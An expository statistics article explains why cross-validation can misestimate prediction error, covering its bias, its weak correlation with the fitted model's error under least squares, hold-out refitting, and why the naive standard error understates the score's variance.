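# Why cross-validation can misestimate prediction error, and what corrects it

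## What is cross-validation, and which errors could it be estimating?

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictor will do on new data from only the data that went into building it. The analyst sets part of the data aside, fits a predictor to the rest, scores its predictions for the part set aside, and repeats this with other parts. Scientists and engineers use the result to report a method's accuracy and to choose between methods. In small samples the estimate can be far off, and judging how far requires saying which of several possible errors it is supposed to estimate.

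The data are n observations, each consisting of features x and a response y, drawn independently from one population. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns a training set into a predictor, and a fitted model is the predictor it returns for a particular training set. For example, if the learning algorithm is least-squares fitting of a fourth-degree polynomial, the curve it fits to a given set of 20 points is a fitted model. A loss function measures how bad a single prediction is, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and response, or by assigning 1 to a wrong class and 0 to a right one.

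The easiest estimate of future error to compute is the apparent error, the average loss of the fitted model on its own training data. It is usually too low because the algorithm fits the model partly to the random noise in the training responses, and new responses will have different noise. The statistician Bradley Efron named the gap between true and apparent error the "optimism". The apparent error becomes less reliable as the algorithm gets more freedom to fit the responses. *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (Efron, 1983) reports a simulation in which a linear classification rule was fitted to 14 cases with two features. The apparent error rate averaged 26.2% and the true one 35.6%. In another setting, with five features and classes further apart, the 14 cases gave an apparent error of 7.2% and a true error of 25.0%.

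### Ways of splitting the data

The obvious remedy is to test on observations that were not used to fit the model. In the hold-out method, the analyst splits the data once, fits the model on one part and averages its loss on the other. This wastes data because the model is fitted to fewer observations than are available, and the test uses few observations too.

K-fold cross-validation gets more out of the same data. It runs as follows:

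1. Divide the n observations at random into K equal parts, called folds.
2. Leave out fold k, fit on the other K−1 folds, and record the loss on each observation in fold k. Each of these is a held-out loss, the loss on an observation under a model that was not trained on it.
3. Do this for every fold, then average all n held-out losses.

Write $I_k$ for the observations in fold k, $\hat f^{(-k)}$ for the model fitted without them, and $\ell$ for the loss. The score is

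$$\mathrm{CV}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in I_k}\ell\big(\hat f^{(-k)}(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Leave-one-out is the case K = n, where every observation forms a fold of its own. Repeated K-fold runs the whole procedure several times with fresh random folds and averages the scores. Monte Carlo cross-validation drops the folds altogether and averages over many independently drawn random train-test splits. One could also try every possible split of a given size, but with 20 observations there are already 184,756 ways to hold out ten of them. For 100 observations the schemes compare like this:

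| Scheme | Models to fit | Training size | Tests per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out, half and half | 1 | 50 | 0 or 1 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 10-fold, repeated 20 times | 200 | 90 | 20 |
| Monte Carlo, 200 splits, 10 held out | 200 | 90 | 20 on average |

The methods in the last two rows require the same amount of computation and differ only in balance. Repeated K-fold tests and trains on every observation equally often. Monte Carlo splitting leaves this to chance, so some observations get more weight than others. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, base their whole analysis on how often each observation is used for testing and training. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) describes K-fold as a balanced approximation, requiring little computation, to an ideal procedure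 that would split the data at random infinitely many times.

Splitting a sample to check a regression goes back at least to a 1931 study by Larson. Allen, Geisser and Stone independently introduced leave-one-out as a general method in the mid-1970s, Stone in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (1974). Geisser also proposed K-fold as a substitute that takes less computation, according to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2018).

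### Three errors

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients and fits a model that predicts a complication. Call the features of these patients X and their outcomes Y. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish three quantities that one might call "the error":

$$\mathrm{Err}_{XY}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f(x_{\text{new}}),y_{\text{new}})\mid X,Y\big],\qquad \mathrm{Err}_X=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Err}_{XY}\mid X\big],\qquad \mathrm{Err}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Err}_{XY}\big].$$

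Err_XY, the error of the fitted model, is the expected loss on future patients of the one model that the hospital now has. Err, the average error, is the average of that loss over models fitted to many hypothetical samples of 200 patients from the same population. Err_X is the average when the same 200 patients keep their features, but their outcomes are redrawn and the model is refitted each time. Err_XY therefore depends on both the features and the outcomes in the sample, Err_X depends only on the features, and Err is a fixed number.

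Which error matters depends on how the estimate will be used. The hospital is about to deploy one model and wants Err_XY, because its patients will be affected only by that model and not by those that other samples would have produced. A researcher asking whether random forests beat logistic regression on samples of this size is comparing learning algorithms, and wants Err. Hardly anyone wants Err_X for its own sake, though it is useful in proofs. In 1983, Efron judged estimators by how close they came to Err_XY, the error of the rule built from the given training set. He wrote that judging them against the average over training sets "seems less appropriate".

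*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) explains how the cross-validation score relates to Err and Err_XY. Each held-out loss is a fair test of one of the K fold models, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the average error of those K models. Its expected value is therefore the algorithm's average error at the smaller training size, n − n/K. Using the score to estimate Err assumes that training on the remaining n/K observations would change the average error little. Using it to estimate Err_XY also assumes that the error of this particular fitted model is close to the average, and in practice the score tracks differences in Err_XY between models poorly. O'Connell and Speiser define the target of cross-validation as the average error at the smaller training size, which is the safest interpretation of the score.

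### Bias, variance and stability

The bias of cross-validation is the difference between the average error at the training size used and the average error at size n. It does not depend on how the folds fall, and more repetitions do not remove it. Since most algorithms do better with more data, the score is on average too high (pessimistic). Bates and colleagues write at one point that the score's mean is typically smaller than Err, but this looks like a slip. Some algorithms do not reliably improve with more data. Arlot and Celisse mention the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the class of the closest training point and whose error need not fall steadily as data are added.

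How much does it amount to? For least squares with p Gaussian features and noise variance σ², formulas in Bates and colleagues' paper imply

$$\mathrm{Err}=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big).$$

With 100 observations, 20 features and σ² = 1, the average error is 1.253. The expected cross-validation score is 1.256 for leave-one-out, 1.290 for ten-fold (about 3% too high) and 1.339 for five-fold (about 7% too high). With two folds, the models train on 50 observations, and the expected score is 1.690, which is 35% too high.

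If the number of features stays fixed while n grows, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible compared with the score's random variation. If the number of features grows in proportion to n and K stays fixed, the bias approaches a positive constant. Bates and colleagues single out sparse regression, which tries to find a few relevant features among many, as the case that needs particular care, because it may behave quite differently on 90% of the data than on all of it.

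In 1989, Burman proposed correcting the bias by adding the apparent error of the full-data model to the cross-validation score and subtracting the average loss of the K models trained during cross-validation, measured on all n observations. For least-squares linear regression, this removes the bias as n grows.

A cross-validation score can be right on average and still be far off in any single study. Its variance has two parts. Sampling variance comes from drawing a different sample from the same population, and split noise comes from dividing the same sample into different folds. Anyone can see split noise by rerunning ten-fold cross-validation with a new random seed, but this doesn't reveal sampling variance, because the analyst has only one sample. Leave-one-out has no split noise, since there is only one way to leave out each observation once.

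Both bias and variance depend on how strongly the algorithm reacts to small changes in its training data. Stability is the degree to which a fitted model, or its loss, stays the same when one training observation changes. Lei defines leave-one-out stability by the typical change when one observation is removed, and perturb-one stability by the typical change when one is replaced with a fresh draw. An estimator can be stable in the second sense but not the first. Lei's example is an artificial estimator that returns the sample mean when n is even and the sample mean plus one when n is odd. Replacing an observation hardly changes its output, but deleting one shifts it by about one. Cross-validation deletes observations, so a shift like that would become part of its bias.

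In *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) distinguish hypothesis stability, under which a model's predictions barely change when the training data change slightly, from the weaker loss stability, under which only its error barely changes. Loss stability is more relevant to estimating error. One of their test cases is an algorithm that ignores the features and always predicts whichever class was more common in training. In a population split evenly between two classes, changing one training observation can flip the algorithm's prediction for every future case, but its error stays at 50%.

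Stability does buy guarantees. Lei restates a result of Bousquet and Elisseeff from 2002 for leave-one-out. If the loss never exceeds B, and deleting one observation changes the loss on a new case by at most ε on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{CV}_n-\mathrm{Err}_{XY})^2\big]\le \frac{B^2}{n}+6B\varepsilon .$$

So the score approaches the error of the fitted model as n grows, provided ε goes to zero. In a small sample the bound is weak. For example, if a classifier is trained on 100 cases and deleting one case changes whether it is right on 1% of new cases, then B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.07, and its square root is 0.26. The guarantee therefore allows a typical miss of up to 26 percentage points, though the real miss may well be much smaller.

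### Twenty points and a fourth-degree polynomial

An example in Efron's *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) involves most of these difficulties. Efron simulated 20 points from a known curve, a sloping line plus a cosine wave, with normal noise of variance 2. He fitted a fourth-degree polynomial (five coefficients) by least squares.

The apparent error was 1.99. Because the true curve is known in a simulation, Efron could also compute the true error of the fitted polynomial, which is the noise variance plus the average squared distance between the fitted and true curves, or 2 + 0.40 = 2.40. The apparent error was too low, as expected, but on this one dataset it was closer to the true error than the leave-one-out estimate of 3.59, which was too high by half.

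One point, at x = 6.0, accounted for 40% of the leave-one-out score. The 20 squared held-out errors sum to about 72, and this point contributed nearly 29. Its prediction missed by about 5.4, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. The squared errors at the other 19 points average about 2.27. Efron attributes the large error to the small sample, in which removing one point can change the predictions a great deal.

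In least squares, the held-out error at a point equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly that point pulls the fitted curve towards itself. With five coefficients and 20 points, h averages 0.25, and at a point with that value leave-one-out multiplies the squared residual by about 1.8. The factor increases with h. Stone noticed in 1974, for straight-line fits, that cross-validation gives extra weight to residuals far from the centre of the x values.

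The sample was probably unlucky too. If a fourth-degree polynomial can follow the true curve closely, its apparent error should average about 2 × 15/20 = 1.5, but here it was 1.99. Large residuals raise the leave-one-out score whether or not the fitted curve is bad. This is sampling variance, and reshuffling the folds could not have reduced it, because there is only one way to split the data for leave-one-out.

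Efron's "true error" of 2.40 is for the one fitted curve, as Err_XY is, but it averages over the 20 observed x values, whereas Err_XY averages over new x values from the population. Some of those new values would fall between the observed points or beyond the outermost ones, where a polynomial tends to do worse. Leave-one-out is nearly unbiased for Err, which averages over both new x values and training sets, and Efron expects Err to be larger than his true error. Some of the difference between 3.59 and 2.40 may therefore come from the difference in targets, though one dataset isn't enough to tell how much.

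## Does the score describe the model that was fitted?

Suppose the hospital's 200 patients are an unlucky sample, and the model fitted to them is worse than the learning algorithm usually produces from 200 patients. The cross-validation score is informative about that particular model only if it tends to be higher when the model is worse. Otherwise, the score describes only how the algorithm does on average, and the hospital's model could be well below average without the score reflecting it.

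Simulations have long suggested that the score is only weakly correlated with Err_XY. *On The Smoothness of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators Of Classifier Performance* (2019) cites Efron's 1983 simulations as an early case of this "weak correlation". It also summarises a 1995 mathematical analysis by the statistician Ping Zhang, who concluded that nobody should use cross-validation to estimate the error of a rule conditional on its training set. In *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, Efron and Tibshirani (1997) still judged estimators by how well they predicted Err_XY, because that is often what one wants to know, but they conceded that none of the methods correlated very well with it from sample to sample. In a later simulation that Efron based on transplant data, the score even fell as the true error rose. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman also ran simulations for the 2009 edition of their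 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. According to Langaas's lecture notes, *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning* (2023), they found that cross-validation estimates Err best, although the aim is to estimate Err_XY.

### A proof for least squares

Bates and colleagues explained the pattern by proving that, for ordinary least squares, the link can vanish altogether. They assume the standard linear model $y_i=x_i^\top\theta+\varepsilon_i$, in which the noise terms are independent of the features and of each other and follow one normal distribution with variance σ². The analyst estimates θ by least squares, obtaining coefficients $\hat\theta$, and measures loss by squared error. Their Theorem 1 states that, for given features X, the score and the error of the fitted model are independent:

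$$\mathrm{CV}_K\ \perp\ \mathrm{Err}_{XY}\ \mid\ X .$$

The proof is short:

1. Given X, the coefficients are independent of the residuals $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta$. Least squares divides the noise in the n responses into a part that the p features can reproduce and a part perpendicular to it. The reproducible part moves the coefficients, and the perpendicular part ends up in the residuals. Perpendicular components of normal noise with equal variance are independent.
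2. Given X and the division into folds, the score depends only on the residuals. To see this, add $x_i^\top\kappa$ to every response, where κ is any vector of p numbers. The coefficients of each fold model then shift by exactly κ, its predictions shift by as much as the responses do, and every held-out error stays the same. Now choose $\kappa=-\hat\theta$. This turns the responses into the residuals without changing the score, so anyone could compute the score from the residuals alone.
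3. Err_XY depends only on the coefficients. With features of mean zero and covariance Σ, it equals $\sigma^2+(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma(\hat\theta-\theta)$.
4. The score is therefore a function of the residuals and Err_XY a function of the coefficients. By step 1, they are independent.

In the simplest case there are no features, and the model predicts new measurements by the average $\bar y$ of n old ones. Its expected squared error is $\sigma^2+(\bar y-\mu)^2$, where μ and σ² are the true mean and variance of the measurements, so it predicts badly when $\bar y$ is far from μ. The leave-one-out score equals the ordinary sample variance times n/(n−1). But the sample variance measures how far the measurements lie from their own average, and it would be the same if all of them had shifted together. For normal data it is independent of $\bar y$, so the score carries no information about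 how far $\bar y$ is from μ. A regression with p features has the same problem, except that its fitted coefficients can be off in p directions instead of one.

The independence holds across repeated samples from one population, with θ and σ² fixed. An analyst who doesn't know σ² still learns a lot from the score, because noisy responses raise both the score and the error of any fitted model. But the analyst can't learn from the score whether the fitted coefficients are closer to the truth than usual.

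Bates and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of two datasets. Imagine that two laboratories run the same experiment at the same 100 settings, so that they share X, and record independent responses Y and Y′. Each fits a model and cross-validates it. Then

$$\big(\mathrm{Err}_{XY},\ \mathrm{CV}(X,Y)\big)\ \overset{d}{=}\ \big(\mathrm{Err}_{XY},\ \mathrm{CV}(X,Y')\big),$$

where the sign means that both pairs have the same joint distribution. For judging its own model, the first laboratory has no reason to prefer its own score to the one computed from the other laboratory's data.

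Switching to another estimator doesn't avoid this problem. Step 2 relies on a property that Bates and colleagues call linear invariance, meaning that adding a linear function of the features to the responses leaves the estimate unchanged. They show that bootstrap estimates and Mallows's C_p, a covariance penalty for linear regression, also have this property. The same steps work for squared error and any other loss that depends only on the difference between prediction and response. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) gives an example with absolute error, 90 observations, ten features and normal noise. Over many simulated datasets, the score averaged 0.859 and the fitted models' error averaged 0.851. Although these averages are close, the steps above imply that the score is independent of the fitted model's error for any given set of features.

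### How much the mismatch costs

Theorem 1 holds the features fixed. In practice each new sample brings new features as well, and these could in principle link the score to Err_XY, because an awkward set of features might raise both. Theorem 2 shows that this link is weak. It assumes normally distributed features and lets n and p grow in proportion, with n larger than p. The variance of Err_XY splits into a part due to the responses and a part due to the features:

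$$\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{Err}_{XY})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{Err}_{XY}\mid X)\big]}_{\text{order }1/n}+\underbrace{\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{Err}_X)}_{\text{order }1/n^2}.$$

The features thus account for a share of the variation that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The score and Err_XY can be correlated only through the features, so their correlation is at most the standard deviation of Err_X divided by that of Err_XY. This ratio shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the correlation also goes to zero. Bates and colleagues checked the rates in simulations with five observations per feature. The average distance from Err shrank like $n^{-0.50}$ for Err_XY and $n^{-1.01}$ for Err_X, almost exactly as the theorem predicts.

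If the score and Err_XY are uncorrelated, the expected squared miss splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{CV}_K-\mathrm{Err}_{XY})^2\big]\approx\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CV}_K]-\mathrm{Err}\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{CV}_K)}_{\text{variance of the score}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{Err}_{XY})}_{\text{variance of the target}} .$$

When the cross-validation score is used to estimate Err, the average error over training sets, its expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Using it to estimate Err_XY, the error of the fitted model, adds the variance of Err_XY. The score therefore estimates Err more precisely than Err_XY, even though the analyst has only one training set.

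We can calculate the size of the extra term from the formulas in the proof of Theorem 2. In the table below, σ² = 1, and the standard deviation of the score is an approximation for leave-one-out that assumes every observation has the same pull h on its own prediction.

| n | p | Err | SD of Err_XY | SD of Err_X | SD of the score | Variance of Err_XY relative to that of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
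| 100 | 20 | 1.253 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 1.250 | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 0.044 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.010 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.032 | 1% |

With 100 observations and 20 features, the score typically misses Err by 0.20 and Err_XY by 0.22. The typical miss is only about a tenth larger for Err_XY, and the expected squared miss is about a fifth larger. Most of the miss comes from the variance of the score itself, so the score would be a poor guide in a single study even if Err were the only target. Still, someone who knew Err and used it to guess Err_XY would typically be off by only 0.09, and the score could not improve that guess.

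Bates and colleagues simulated this case with independent normal features. They drew multiple feature matrices and simulated 2,000 sets of responses for each. The score estimated Err_X with a lower mean squared error than Err_XY, and the usual 90% intervals around the score covered Err_X more often. The results for Err were close to those for Err_X. The correlation between the score and Err_XY was below 1%, while the formulas above give an upper bound of about 11%.

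The same experiment gave a correlation of 8.5% between the score and the average error of the ten models fitted during cross-validation. A higher correlation makes sense here because cross-validation tests those models on data they weren't trained on. Each model's coefficients equal the full-data coefficients plus a correction that depends on the residuals in the omitted fold, so the residuals carry some information about how good the models are, though the correlation is still very weak.

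Because of the low correlation, an interval for Err_XY has to be wider than one for Err, but it is still possible to construct one. Bates and colleagues propose a method for doing so, called interval NCV.

### Beyond normal noise and least squares

Exact independence depends heavily on normal noise. Zhang (1993), in *On the Estimation of Prediction Errors in Linear Regression Models*, derived the correlation for general noise between an estimate based on the residual variance and a target close to Err_XY, the fitted model's error on new responses at the observed features. With normal noise, Zhang found that the two are independent, three decades before Theorem 1. With other noise, the correlation is positive if extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution and negative if they are rarer.

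The effect needn't be small. If h is equal at every point, the leave-one-out score is a multiple of Zhang's estimate. With one feature for every five observations, his formula then gives a correlation of about +0.35 for double-exponential noise, which has heavy tails, and about −0.35 for uniform noise, which has none. Heavy tails make the correlation positive because a few extreme noise values can both inflate the residuals and throw off the coefficients. The values depend on the ratio of p to n, so the correlation wouldn't fade as n and p grow together, but it fades roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ if p stays fixed. Real data often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so the score of a least-squares fit may track the fitted model's error somewhat better than Theorem 1 suggests. But a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in that error, and Zhang still concluded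 that good estimates of it are generally out of reach.

For other learning algorithms, the evidence comes from simulation. Bates and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data on which the best possible classifier errs 22.5% of the time, varying n and p. The correlation between the score and Err_XY was small but larger than for least squares, and the score was again a slightly more precise estimate of Err than of Err_XY. They also tried ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero to reduce overfitting. The proof doesn't apply to it because adding a linear function of the features to the responses changes how much the coefficients shrink, so ridge regression lacks linear invariance. With little shrinkage the correlation stayed near zero, and with more it rose as high as 15%, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in Err_XY. Bates and colleagues suggest that a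 model that overfits less leaves the data "fresher" for testing, but they don't have a theory for it.

Classification with many features and few cases gives a similar picture. Hanczar, Hua and Dougherty (2007), in *Decorrelation of the True and Estimated Classifier Errors in High-Dimensional Settings*, studied several classification rules on synthetic and real data, with leave-one-out, K-fold and bootstrap estimates. They started from the identity

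$$\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{CV}-\mathrm{Err}_{XY})=\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{CV})+\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{Err}_{XY})-2\rho\,\mathrm{sd}(\mathrm{CV})\,\mathrm{sd}(\mathrm{Err}_{XY}),$$

where ρ is the correlation between estimate and true error. A high ρ would cancel part of the variance. They found that ρ often drops sharply when there are many features, and that this drop does more to spoil the estimates than any increase in the variance of the score. The correlation tended to be much higher when the relevant features were known in advance than when the algorithm had to select them or used them all. In real gene-expression studies the relevant genes are rarely known in advance.

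*Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* gives an example using gene-expression measurements from the tumours of 295 breast cancer patients, 115 with a good prognosis and 180 with a poor one. The researchers drew 50 patients, fitted a linear classifier to ten genes, estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation, and treated its error on the other 245 patients as the true error. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimate was almost useless for predicting the true error, and higher estimates tended to go with slightly lower true errors.

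The design of this experiment may account for some of the downward slope. The training and test patients come from one fixed pool, so a draw that puts many hard-to-classify patients into training leaves fewer for the test. If the same patients were hard for every classifier, this alone would produce a slope of −50/245, or about −0.2. The data show that the relation is weak, but they are less convincing evidence that a high score is a good sign.

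In larger samples with few features, it matters much less whether the target is Err or Err_XY. If p stays fixed while n grows, the score's standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but Err_XY typically lies only about 1/n from Err. In the last row of the table, with 2,000 observations and 20 features, the variance of Err_XY adds 1% to the expected squared miss. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation still goes to zero in this setting, but Err_XY is by then so close to Err that a good estimate of one is a good estimate of both. Lei proves a related result for a wider class of algorithms. Under a stability condition, the large-sample theory for the score is the same whether the target is the average error or the error of the fold models that cross-validation trained. Algorithms with many parameters relative to n may not be stable enough for such results to apply.

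### Testing one model and keeping it

A hold-out score does describe a particular model, as long as the analyst uses the tested model unchanged. Given that model, the test observations are fresh draws from the population, so their average loss is an unbiased estimate of its error. If the model's coefficients are far from the true values, the test errors will be larger on average. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the test responses weren't used to fit the coefficients. The standard error is also straightforward, since the test losses are independent for a given model.

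With 100 observations and 20 features, holding out 20 observations leaves the analyst with a model that is on average about 7% worse than one trained on all 100. The hold-out score also averages only 20 squared errors, so its standard error is about 0.43, twice the standard deviation of the leave-one-out score. With 10,000 observations and 2,000 held out, training on less data would raise the average error by only 0.0005 and the standard error would be about 0.03, so there is little reason not to hold out a test set.

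Cross-validation does not fully avoid this problem, because its n held-out losses can be less informative than n fresh ones. Nachum and colleagues prove that, for algorithms that minimise training error, cross-validation with many folds cannot in the worst case reach the mean squared error of order 1/n that a separate validation set of n observations would give.

After testing a model on held-out data, many analysts refit it to the whole dataset so that no training data is lost. They then deploy the refitted model and report the hold-out score with it. The refitted model is probably better, but they haven't tested it. The hold-out score is linearly invariant, so under the assumptions of Theorem 1 it is independent of the refitted model's error, conditional on the features. The same is true of a cross-validation score.

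Refitting also makes the standard error too small. The hold-out standard error accounts only for the random choice of test observations, but after refitting, the score also differs from the final model's error for three other reasons. The tested model differs by chance from the average model trained on the same number of observations, the final model differs by chance from the average for its own training size, and the final model had more training data. In the example with 100 observations, these differences make the standard error about 8% too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the shortfall persists as n and p grow in proportion, but judge from their simulations that it isn't a major worry in practice.

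Very small test sets are a more serious problem. Bates and colleagues tried 80/20 splits with refitting on census and crime data from US communities. With samples of 50 communities, ten of them in the test set, intervals that should have missed Err_XY 10% of the time missed it 34% of the time. With samples of 100, they missed it 25% of the time. In the simulations, the intervals from splitting were also more than twice as wide as the usual cross-validation intervals.

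*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* proposes a compromise for analysts who keep the tested model. It combines that model's hold-out score with the average score over many other random splits of the same data. The method treats the true errors of the models from different splits as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². Write $\hat e_0$ for the hold-out score of the model of interest, $s_0$ for its standard error, and $\hat\mu$ for the average score over all the splits. The simpler of its two versions is the weighted average

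$$\frac{\hat e_0/s_0^2+\hat\mu/\hat\tau^2}{1/s_0^2+1/\hat\tau^2}.$$

The estimate stays near the cross-validation average when the test set is small, because $s_0$ is then large, and gives more weight to the model's own score when the test set is large or the models differ a lot. In simulations with 150 observations and 50 features, using the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, the cross-validation average did better with a small test set and the hold-out score did better with a large one. The combination was never worse than the better of the two.

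The gains on real data were small. In one test, a random forest trained on 80 hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme, with 220 more held out, had a mean squared error of 17,665 rentals squared. On average, the hold-out score was off by 2,050 and the cross-validation average by 2,040. The two versions of the combined estimate were off by 1,925 and 1,940, an improvement of about 6%.

In small samples the combination also gives little information about the individual model. In the least-squares example with 80 training and 20 test observations, the hold-out score has a standard error of 0.43, while the spread in true error between models trained on different samples of 80 is about 0.13. The model's own hold-out score would get about 8% of the weight. It would get even less if the spread were measured between splits of a single sample, because their training sets overlap and the models are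 more alike. Nearly all the weight would go to the average over splits, which doesn't distinguish this model from the others.

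## Where does the variance come from, and why does the usual error bar miss it?

Suppose ten-fold cross-validation on 100 patients gives 20 wrong predictions. The score is 20%, and most analysts would put an error bar on it. The usual choice is the naive standard error, the standard deviation of the n held-out losses divided by √n:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)^2},$$

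where $e_i$ is the held-out loss on observation i and $\bar e$ is the score. Here 20 losses are 1 and 80 are 0, so their standard deviation is 0.40 and the naive standard error is 0.04. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, from about 13% to 27%.

This calculation would be correct for a single model tested on 100 new patients, because the 100 losses would be independent. In cross-validation, each patient's data are also used to train the models tested on other patients, so the losses are dependent. The naive formula leaves out this dependence, so the error bar is usually too short.

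### Three covariances

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, analysed the dependence through the covariance matrix of the losses, which contains only three different numbers. The observations come independently from one population, and the algorithm ignores their order. All held-out losses therefore have the same variance, and the covariance of two losses depends only on whether the observations share a fold. Bates and colleagues write the three numbers as follows:

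- $a_1$ is the variance of a held-out loss.
- $a_2$ is the covariance of two losses from the same fold.
- $a_3$ is the covariance of two losses from different folds.

The variance of the score is the sum of all n² entries of the matrix, divided by n². With 100 observations in ten folds, there are 100 variances, 900 covariances within folds and 9,000 between folds. In general,

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar e)=\frac{a_1}{n}+\Big(\frac1K-\frac1n\Big)a_2+\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)a_3 .$$

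The naive standard error accounts only for the first term.

Losses in the same fold covary because they all come from one model. If that model is worse than usual, all of its losses tend to be higher. For a given model the losses are independent, so their covariance $a_2$ equals the variance of the fold model's error across training sets and can't be negative.

The covariance between folds has two sources. First, the models for two folds share most of their training data (80 of 90 observations in the example), so a misleading observation in the shared part harms both. Second, each of the two test observations belongs to the training set of the model tested on the other. This second effect can raise or lower the covariance, so $a_3$ can be negative, although Bates and colleagues expect both covariances to be positive in most cases.

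Very weak correlations are enough to spoil the error bar. Take $a_1=0.16$, the variance of a loss that is 1 with probability 20%, and suppose that any two losses have a correlation of 0.01, so that $a_2=a_3=0.0016$. Then

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar e)=0.0016+0.09\times0.0016+0.90\times0.0016\approx0.0032 .$$

Each covariance is small, but there are 9,900 of them and only 100 variances. Together, the covariances double the variance of the estimate, so the standard error is about 0.056 instead of 0.04.

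The spread of the losses doesn't reveal the covariance between them. If $\bar c$ is the average covariance between two different losses, the squared naive standard error has expected value $(a_1-\bar c)/n$, and the true variance is larger by exactly $\bar c$. Positive covariance even makes the naive standard error slightly smaller, because losses that rise and fall together lie closer to their own average. The table shows the consequences for 100 observations and a 20% error rate, assuming that the score is normally distributed around its target.

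| Average correlation between losses | True standard error | Typical naive standard error | How often a 90% interval misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 10% |
| 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 0.069 | 0.040 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.039 | 51% |

More data doesn't necessarily make the covariances negligible. With many algorithms, each observation has less influence on the fitted model as n grows, and the correlations between the errors on different observations shrink roughly like 1/n. But the number of pairs of errors grows like n², so the covariances can make up the same share of the variance at every sample size.

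Bates and colleagues ran a simulation in which naive intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Each of their 1,000 datasets had 90 observations and 1,000 independent normal features, only four of which affected the outcome. The best possible classifier would err 20% of the time. They fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty of fixed strength and ran ten-fold cross-validation on each dataset.

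The naive formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, which makes the intervals too short by a factor of about 1.6. A normal interval shortened by that much misses 31% of the time, so the underestimated variance is enough to explain the whole failure. By the formula above, an average correlation of only about 0.018 between losses would produce this underestimate. Such a correlation is plausible here. With 1,000 features and 90 observations, some irrelevant features will look useful by chance, and since any two of the ten models share 72 of their 81 training observations, several models are likely to use the same irrelevant features and make related errors.

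### Why one run can't supply the missing part

If analysts knew $a_2$ and $a_3$, they could add the missing terms. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that estimating both from the losses can't work in general, because no function of the losses from one run of K-fold cross-validation has an expected value equal to the variance of the score under every distribution.

The reason is that one run provides only one score. The argument goes roughly like this:

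1. Let μ be the expected held-out loss. The average squared loss has expected value $a_1+\mu^2$. The average product of two losses has expected value $a_2+\mu^2$ if they come from the same fold and $a_3+\mu^2$ if they come from different folds.
2. The variance of the score is a weighted sum of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the weights in the formula above add up to 1. The same weighted sum of the three averages therefore has expected value $\mathrm{var}(\bar e)+\mu^2$. In fact, this sum is just the square of the score.
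3. Any other weights would get the contribution of $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$ wrong. The analyst would have to subtract μ², but every available product of losses contains a variance or covariance as well.
4. More complicated functions of the losses don't help. If the losses are jointly normal, the differences between them are independent of the score and carry no information about its variance. What remains is a single draw from a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance v are both unknown. A function of that draw with expected value v for every μ would have to be the constant v, which the analyst doesn't know.

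In the worked example, two different situations can look the same. With ten folds of ten, the spread of the losses within folds gives an unbiased estimate of $a_1-a_2$, and the spread of the fold averages gives an unbiased estimate of $a_1+9a_2-10a_3$, so there are two equations for three unknowns. Both expressions equal 0.1584 if $a_1=0.16$ and $a_2=a_3=0.0016$, but also if the losses are independent with variance 0.1584, which corresponds to an error rate of 19.7% instead of 20%. The variance of the score is 0.0032 in the first case and 0.0016 in the second.

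The theorem rules out only estimators that are unbiased for every distribution, and a slightly biased estimator can still be useful. The naive standard error is also fine if the algorithm is stable enough for the covariances to be negligible. If the algorithm ignores its training data and always returns the same model, the losses are independent and the naive formula is exactly unbiased.

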